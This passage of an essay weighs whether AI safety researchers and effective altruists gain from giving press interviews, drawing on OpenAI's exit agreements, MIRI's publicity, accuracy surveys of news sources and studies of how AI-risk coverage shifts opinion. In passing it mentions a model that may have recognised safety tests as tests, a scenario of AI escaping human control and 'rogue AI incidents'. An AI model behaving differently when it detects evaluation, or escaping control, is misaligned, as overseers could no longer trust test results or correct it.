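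She then makes her points, at most three. One might be that the model did well on the safety tests but may have recognised that they were tests. She explains this with a simple analogy, repeats it in other words and asks the reporter a question to check that he has understood. EarthScope, an American geophysics organisation, advises scientists to interrupt if the interview is ending before they have made all their points. These steps make the main point more likely to appear in the article, but the reporter's editors may still cut the qualifications, and corrections are hard to get after publication.

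Then the reporter asks her why two of her colleagues left the company. She says she doesn't want to talk about that, which works better than a vague answer. He may ask again a few minutes later in different words, or bluff by asking why the company fired them. Any explanation she gave would then confirm that they were fired. Her refusal doesn't stop him from asking somebody else, and no agreement with a reporter releases her from a contract with her employer.

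### OpenAI's exit agreements

For years OpenAI used such contracts to stop former employees from criticising it. Kelsey Piper, then a reporter at Vox, described the practice in an interview with McKenzie, *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper*. Departing employees learned that OpenAI would cancel their vested equity, which they had already earned, unless they signed an agreement never to disparage the company. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Piper had heard rumours about the non-disparagement terms years earlier, but only discovered the threat to people's equity when she began investigating in 2024.

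Her first article appeared on 17 May 2024. Willison (2024) quoted its central passage the same day, including the estimate that the equity was likely worth millions of dollars. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reprints his statement that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. The following week Vox published leaked documents. Gizmodo reported that they showed Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat. On 23 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company promised not to cancel any vested equity and released most former employees from the clause, with an exception where the promise not to disparage was mutual.

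The change took six days, after the agreements had drawn little public attention for years. Some people doubted that OpenAI had released everyone from the agreements, because few former employees said so publicly. Piper replied in an online discussion that about half a dozen of her sources had told her they had been released, and that she would probably have heard from anyone who hadn't.

This is strong evidence for one part of utilistrutil's argument. Insiders with documents told a reporter about a specific practice, and the company ended it. Anyone who had signed the agreement broke it just by telling Piper about it, so they needed a reporter they could trust. Piper had covered OpenAI since 2018 and took seriously its talk of transforming the world, which many other journalists dismissed as hype. Her sources could probably have met even Yudkowsky's condition for talking to a reporter. An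 outside expert who comments on a new model has no such document to offer, so this episode is little evidence of what such interviews achieve.

Insiders can also go to the press with too few specifics. In June 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees told the New York Times that the company was racing recklessly. One organiser, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on governance at OpenAI. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint from him in the article, that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that other agreements with OpenAI still prevented the employees from saying more. Fortune (2025) reported that twelve former employees criticised the company in a court brief in April 2025. One of them, Todor Markov, called Altman "a person of low integrity", which could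 have cost him his equity under OpenAI's old terms.

### AI 2027 and MIRI's book

Kokotajlo later led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that describes step by step how AI could escape human control within a few years. Scott Alexander was a co-author. Kevin Roose, who had also reported the whistleblowers' complaints, covered it in the New York Times, four years after another reporter there published Alexander's surname against his wishes. A boycott of the whole newspaper, which some of Aaronson's readers had wanted, would have ruled out Roose's article. A newspaper article will always drop qualifications, but interested readers could read the full scenario, which partly answers the fidelity argument.

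The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did technical research for most of its history and now largely warns the public and governments about AI. In September 2025 its co-founder, Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky sought attention for the book despite his first rule about reporters.

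Some of the attention was hostile. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz called the two authors "anti-AI grifters" in her newsletter, which a critic of hers quotes in *I Hate Journalism's Culture Of Casual Calumny*. She wrote that the book's publicist invited her to an event in Los Angeles and confirmed her place, then told her a few days later not to come because she was too critical of Silicon Valley. The critic thought Lorenz's attacks were often unfair, but called the organisers "very silly" and said they were practically asking for bad coverage. This episode is not an example of harm from talking to the press, because the newsletter followed from shutting a reporter out and nobody had misused an interview.

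Other coverage focused on Yudkowsky himself. The magazine Arc presented him as a writer of fan fiction whose eccentric vision the world was catching up with. It also quoted an old joke Alexander had made about him in a LessWrong comment, and could do all this without interviewing either man.

A more serious problem followed on 10 April 2026, when a Molotov cocktail hit the gate of Altman's home. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about the book. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was among those who blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". A post about a book is weak evidence that the book caused an attack, but the accusation could still harm everyone who warns about AI. Declining interviews would not have protected MIRI from it, because the complaint was about what its leaders had published.

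### Between silence and interviews

A source who distrusts reporters can still get ideas into print. They can answer a reporter's questions in a public post, so that readers can compare any quote with the original. Davis takes a similar approach to conversations. He recommends making your own recording and getting permission to publish it, which he calls being "on the record in both directions". He still talks to Metz often, though he doesn't think Metz is very good at his job. A recording may put reporters on guard, though, and some reporters find written exchanges slower and less human than a conversation.

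A source who writes an opinion article chooses every sentence except, usually, the headline. Some of the best articles about AI risk have been opinion pieces, according to utilistrutil. But critics can quote selectively from opinion pieces too. Yudkowsky argued in TIME magazine in 2023 for an international halt to advanced AI training, and wrote that governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing an illegal data centre. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, later quoted the line about the airstrike to show readers what he had "actually advocated". Yudkowsky did write the line, but quoting it alone leaves out the treaty that the airstrike was supposed to enforce.

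Tarbell, an organisation that trains journalists to cover AI, addresses the cause Greer identified, that reporters don't know the subject well enough to choose a fair frame. utilistrutil argued that people who like Tarbell should like giving interviews even more, because experts who already work in AI safety can teach reporters at less cost and on a larger scale. This seems right about cost, but a phone call on deadline teaches less than a training programme, and a reporter may reasonably want to learn from someone who isn't also trying to influence the article.

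MIRI's communications team went further and launched its own newsroom, AI StopWatch, in May 2026. Mitch Howe, a former classroom teacher on the team, says AI news confuses outsiders because it starts from incompatible assumptions. On the same day, a reader may read that AI will take every job and that it is a useless scam. Over six months, he and his colleagues collected about 3,400 articles, videos and other items, and had the AI model Claude identify up to four unstated assumptions in each. He found that items treating AI as a threat to human survival became modestly more common after the attack on Altman's home, but items calling such fears dangerous or cynical soon outnumbered them. He calls the method crude and tells readers not to rely much on the charts.

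StopWatch publishes two to five posts a day in plain language and turns them into an evening email and a 10-to-20-minute podcast. Howe wanted something he could recommend to his mother, his representative in Congress, or a journalist without contacts in the AI world. He is open about its slant, and its tagline is "Dispatches from a world racing to extinction."

Reporters can't garble what StopWatch publishes, but people have to choose to read it, and that tagline will probably appeal most to those who are already worried. A newspaper article also reaches people who weren't looking for news about AI risk. In his LessWrong announcement, Howe told readers that they probably weren't the project's main audience and asked them to share it with people who followed AI less closely. He didn't say how many outsiders read it or whether it had changed anyone's mind. A colleague reposted the announcement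 on the EA Forum, where a commenter guessed that the project took a lot of resources and asked how many staff worked on it. If journalists use StopWatch as Howe hopes, it could also reach outsiders through their articles, but then MIRI would again depend on reporters to get its ideas right.

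## What the evidence says on the points in dispute

People on both sides argue mostly from their own interviews and those of their friends, but researchers have been collecting more systematic evidence for decades. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) traces the usual method of measuring accuracy to Mitchell Charnley, who in 1936 sent 1,000 newspaper articles to the people cited in them and asked them to mark the errors. They found errors in 46% of the articles.

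### How often reporters get their sources wrong

Scott Maier used the same method in a much larger American study, published in 2005. He sent each of 4,800 articles from 14 newspapers to one of its main sources, and 68% replied. They found at least one factual error in 48% of the stories and a misquotation in 21%. About as many complained that the story distorted their quotes or took them out of context. Porlezza and Russ-Mohl put the share of stories with any error at 61%, counting subjective ones such as sensationalism.

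Most of these errors did not bother the sources much. They rated the factual errors 2.8 on average, on a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major), and only 3% said they would be reluctant to act as a source again. In the Swiss replication, sources found factual errors in 60% of stories, and just 1% were reluctant. These findings differ sharply from Habryka's impression that almost everyone he knew regretted their interviews. But he also complained that sources have no way to object, and Maier's work supports him on this. Slate reported that 130 of Maier's sources had asked for a correction and the newspapers had printed four.

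When sources found errors, they most often blamed the reporter's lack of understanding. This fits Greer's account of the press better than a theory of malice. Sources blamed themselves for about 1% of the faulty stories. Reporters often insist that the same stories were accurate, and one earlier researcher concluded that many supposed errors are differences of opinion. Another found that sources are less critical of reporters they know personally, so Yudkowsky's exception for reporters one knows may make sources happier without improving the articles.

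Scientists seem even happier with their media coverage. For a 2008 paper in *Science*, Hans Peter Peters and colleagues surveyed 1,354 epidemiology and stem-cell researchers in the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain and France. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where one co-author was a professor, 57% found their latest media appearance mostly positive and 6% were unhappy with it. *Scientists and the Mass Media* (2008) reports that 46% thought press contact had mostly helped their careers and 3% thought it had mostly hurt them. Physics World's *Quote me fairly, I’m a scientist!* (2008) noted little difference between the two fields, although stem cells were a contentious subject at the time.

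A newer survey shows that researchers can view their media work positively and still be attacked for speaking publicly. In Science Media Centre Spain's *More than half of researchers who communicate science in the media*, 83% of 237 researchers described their media work as positive or very positive, but 51% had suffered an attack after talking about science in public. Among those who spoke about Covid-19, 74% had. The centre ran the survey in 2024 among people it had already approached as sources, and only 17% replied, so these figures are rough.

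Scientists expect worse treatment than these surveys describe. Marcinkowski, de Haas and Kohler (2026), in *Trust undone*, asked 4,089 scientists in Germany how confident they were that a journalist would report their information correctly. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 2.5, with 1.9 for tabloids and 2.8 for national newspapers. The researchers told them to go by what they had "experienced or heard", so the answers mix experience with hearsay. Because the German and Spanish surveys covered different people, the gap between them doesn't prove that the fear is exaggerated.

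The rationalists' and effective altruists' own reports vary just as widely. Grace has few complaints, and Schwiecker had none about his 20 to 30 journalists. His record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if one journalist in ten wrote a bad article, a person who spoke to 20 would still have a 12% chance of getting no bad articles, and a person who spoke to 30 would have a 4% chance. Dawn Drescher, also in Germany, described a different experience in the comments under Arepo's post. A journalist who seemed genuine came to about two meetups in Berlin and then published an article that made fun of the group, after which Drescher stopped talking to journalists.

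Schwiecker mostly answered questions about where to give money, whereas Drescher's group was itself the subject of the article. The surveys provide little evidence about people in Drescher's position. Peters's respondents were researchers whom reporters consulted about their work, and Maier's were most often government officials, who deal with the press as part of their job. The closest evidence comes from Ruth Palmer's interviews with ordinary people who had appeared in the news, which she describes in *Americans Should Not Fear the Media* (The Saturday Evening Post, 2019). Most of them liked the reporter and felt they had benefited, though controversial stories almost always brought online abuse or commentary. But one of her examples is a woman who survived a gang shooting, and readers will sympathise with her more readily than with a subculture that has unusual beliefs. The surveys are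 somewhat reassuring for an AI safety researcher whom a reporter asks to explain a finding, but nobody has measured the risk for someone whose community is the subject of the story.

### Whether refusing improves the article

The best-documented refusal is by the EA Hotel in Blackpool, a hostel that offered effective altruists up to two years of free living and turned away the *Economist*'s reporter. In Arepo's account, the reporter got in touch soon after the hotel opened and sounded excited and very positive on the phone. Arepo encouraged him to visit, but a friend then urged the hotel not to engage, so the hotel asked him to stay away. He came anyway. The published article said that none of the residents was keen to talk, and ended with a local hotelier complaining, in strong language, that the altruists' party had kept his guests awake.

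The friend was Holly Morgan, who gave her own version in the comments. She was running three retreats at the hotel and was close to breaking point. As far as she knew, nobody had invited the reporter. She wrote to him politely that the hotel was full and the owner away, and gave him the owner's address to arrange an interview. Three days later he said he would come the next day, and in the morning he wrote that he was already on his way and that his editor wanted the piece that week. After she turned him away, he knocked on doors. The owner eventually spoke to him off the record. Morgan had read CEA's advice, but she was also influenced by her friends' experiences with journalists and feared that publicity would attract freeloaders.

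She doesn't know whether she made the right decision. Arepo thought her details were consistent with the original account, and corrected it to say that her advice came mostly from her own experience. Todd drew the opposite lesson to Arepo's and thought the bigger mistake was agreeing to a visit at all.

In both accounts, the hotel had the same problem: the noise complaint had some basis, and the reporter could get it without anyone's cooperation. Morgan had been leading evening activities and later sent the neighbours cards to apologise. The owner did talk to the reporter, but only off the record, so the reporter heard his side and could not print it. An interview on the record might have given readers something besides the noise, but it might also have given the reporter more to mock.

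Refusing to talk to journalists doesn't keep a person out of the news either. One of the Swedish researchers in *Coping with an antagonistic climate* said a well-known right-wing figure had misrepresented their work in an opinion article. The researcher didn't correct it, and was dismayed by how many people believed it.

Comparing many articles would be of limited help. Devin Kalish, a commenter under Arepo's post, noticed that the articles that best reflected EA tended to include interviews with effective altruists, while the worst generally had none. But a reporter who wants to be fair is more likely to ask for interviews, and people are more likely to refuse a reporter who seems hostile, so the articles with interviews would be better even if the interviews made no difference. Complaints from people who gave interviews, on the other hand, can make interviews look more harmful than they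 are. As another commenter, John Maxwell, pointed out, it is easy to say that you talked to a journalist and the article was inaccurate, but much harder to show that it would have been better if you hadn't.

Maxwell proposed flipping a coin to decide whether to accept each interview request, so that any consistent difference between the two groups of articles would come from the interviews. The experiment would test whether accepting makes an article more likely to appear, and whether it makes the article more accurate, fairer or more useful as criticism. He meant the proposal partly as a joke, but said he would be delighted to read that someone had declined to comment because the coin had put them in the wrong group.

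If 30% of articles turn out badly when the source refuses to talk and 20% when the source agrees, an experiment that decided by coin toss whether to talk would need nearly 600 requests to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At the rate journalists approached Schwiecker, he would need roughly 60 to 90 years. A whole community could do it faster, but a reporter who was refused by one member could ask another, so everyone would have to follow the same toss for each story. Somebody would also have to judge the articles without knowing the result of the toss.

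One reply to Maxwell was that after ten years spent collecting a hundred cases, the media would have changed too much for the answer to matter. Maxwell answered that people can decide before the final result is in, like a gambler who plays the slot machine that has paid best so far but keeps trying the others. A community could do this informally by accepting somewhat more low-stakes interviews and recording every outcome, including the dull ones.

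### Whether coverage changes minds about AI

Before it adopted the fidelity model, CEA tried to measure what publicity was worth. Its EA Outreach project reviewed MacAskill's August 2014 article for the online magazine Quartz, which criticised the Ice Bucket Challenge, a fundraising craze. The article drew about 30 times as many views as his median piece. It sent about 10,000 visitors to GiveWell, which recommends charities, and 9,000 to Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income. MacAskill estimated that the GiveWell visitors gave between $5,000 and $50,000. Three people who mentioned an online article made pledges worth about $1 million in total, though he doubted that all three were sincere.

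He concluded that the immediate benefits didn't justify the time, because perhaps one article in twenty would do as well. He expected more from the contacts, credibility and practice that publicity brings. Most of this evidence concerns an article he wrote himself, but the article led to some interviews. On one BBC radio programme, a colleague of his and a co-founder of GiveWell discussed SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections, and the presenter decided to donate to it. SCI thought the publicity might have brought in up to £10,000.

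Beliefs about AI are harder to measure than donations. In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such risks, showed news articles or videos to 500 American and Dutch participants. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. But each person answered the same question before and after, and the study had no comparison group, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

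Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used a stronger design. In three surveys, they randomly assigned 10,800 American and British participants to read either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits. In two of the surveys, the headlines about a threat to humanity raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale, the effect was weak enough that it could have been chance. The headlines did not consistently reduce worry about present harms, an effect some critics of talk about extinction had feared. Participants still thought those harms much more likely than a catastrophe.

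A longer format did not produce an obviously larger effect. In March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then answered questions for most of an hour. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the survey answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The respondents had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and Soares co-wrote the paper.

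None of these three studies reports whether the change lasted or whether people could explain the argument afterwards. The fidelity model is about the second question, so the studies neither support nor refute it.

A source who also wants people to support a policy has to do more than alarm them. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, based on an Oxford master's dissertation, reports on a study of 1,200 Americans. Fear and a credible message made them think AI was more dangerous, but persuading them that regulation would work seemed to do even more to increase their support for it. Someone with three points to make in an interview should probably use one to talk about the remedy. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation and that campaigners should talk about harms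 closer to people's lives. The headline experiments fit this advice, though they didn't test mobilisation.

Many Americans are already worried about the pace of AI. In a February survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, and 2% thought it was too slow.

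Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, just after ChatGPT let millions of people try the technology themselves. It was still 52% in June 2026. The survey doesn't show that interviews caused the worry, and the timing suggests other causes.

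Awareness of extinction risk from AI, by contrast, has risen in one group's surveys. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports a survey in which about 300 Americans recruited online were asked to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. The share who named AI without prompting rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey. The group suspects that the latest rise came from faster progress in AI and a summer of rogue AI incidents that drew heavy press attention. If so, reporters helped spread the idea, but they were covering real events and might have done so without interviewing any safety researchers. The group calls its method rough and doesn't think the 34% means much on its own.

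### Who pays and who gains

Arepo suggested asking separately whether an interview is good for the person who gives it and whether it is good for the world, two questions that are often merged in the advice. Arepo's instinct was that interviews are more often good for the world than for the person interviewed, so an altruist should sometimes talk to a reporter even if the article will be unflattering.

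The Spanish survey shows the personal risks. About 30% of the researchers had received insults, 3% had seen their personal data published, and just under 2% had received death threats. Women reported attacks more often than men (57% versus 46%). Some of the harm reaches everyone else, because after about one in six bad experiences the researcher stopped talking to the media or the public.

Two invented cases show how far the two answers can differ. In the first, a junior AI safety researcher is considering an interview about a test she ran. A bad article would hurt her badly, because her employer and strangers online would blame her, but it would do less damage to the cause. In the second, the founder of a group with 200 members has a book to promote, and a reporter wants to write about the group. A bad article would do the founder little harm, but each member would lose half a point, for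 a total of 100 points. The chance of a bad article is 10% in both cases.

| Illustrative points | Ordinary article | Bad article | Average result | Worth it if the risk is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher | +1 | −20 | −1.1 | 5% |
| Her cause | +5 | −10 | +3.5 | 33% |
| Founder | +3 | −5 | +2.2 | 38% |
| Founder's group | +2 | −100 | −8.2 | 2% |

The researcher will refuse an interview that would help her cause, while the founder will accept one that is too risky for the group. Advising everyone to be more careful makes the first problem worse, and advising more openness worsens the second. The researcher needs someone to take on part of her risk. The Spanish scientists asked their institutions for training and for protection against attacks, and an AI safety organisation could offer its staff both. The founder's group needs some say in the decision, as Todd proposed.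 It also can't rely on the founder's good record with reporters, because twenty or thirty successful interviews are too few to reliably tell a 2% risk from a 10% one.

The table assumes that no article appears if the source refuses. If the reporter will write about the group anyway, as the *Economist*'s did, most of the 100 points may be lost whatever the founder decides, and only the difference an interview makes should count. Maxwell's coin would have measured that difference. The table also leaves out effects on the public. An article that exposes real misconduct can badly harm a group and still be worth publishing, as Piper's reporting on OpenAI's exit agreements was.
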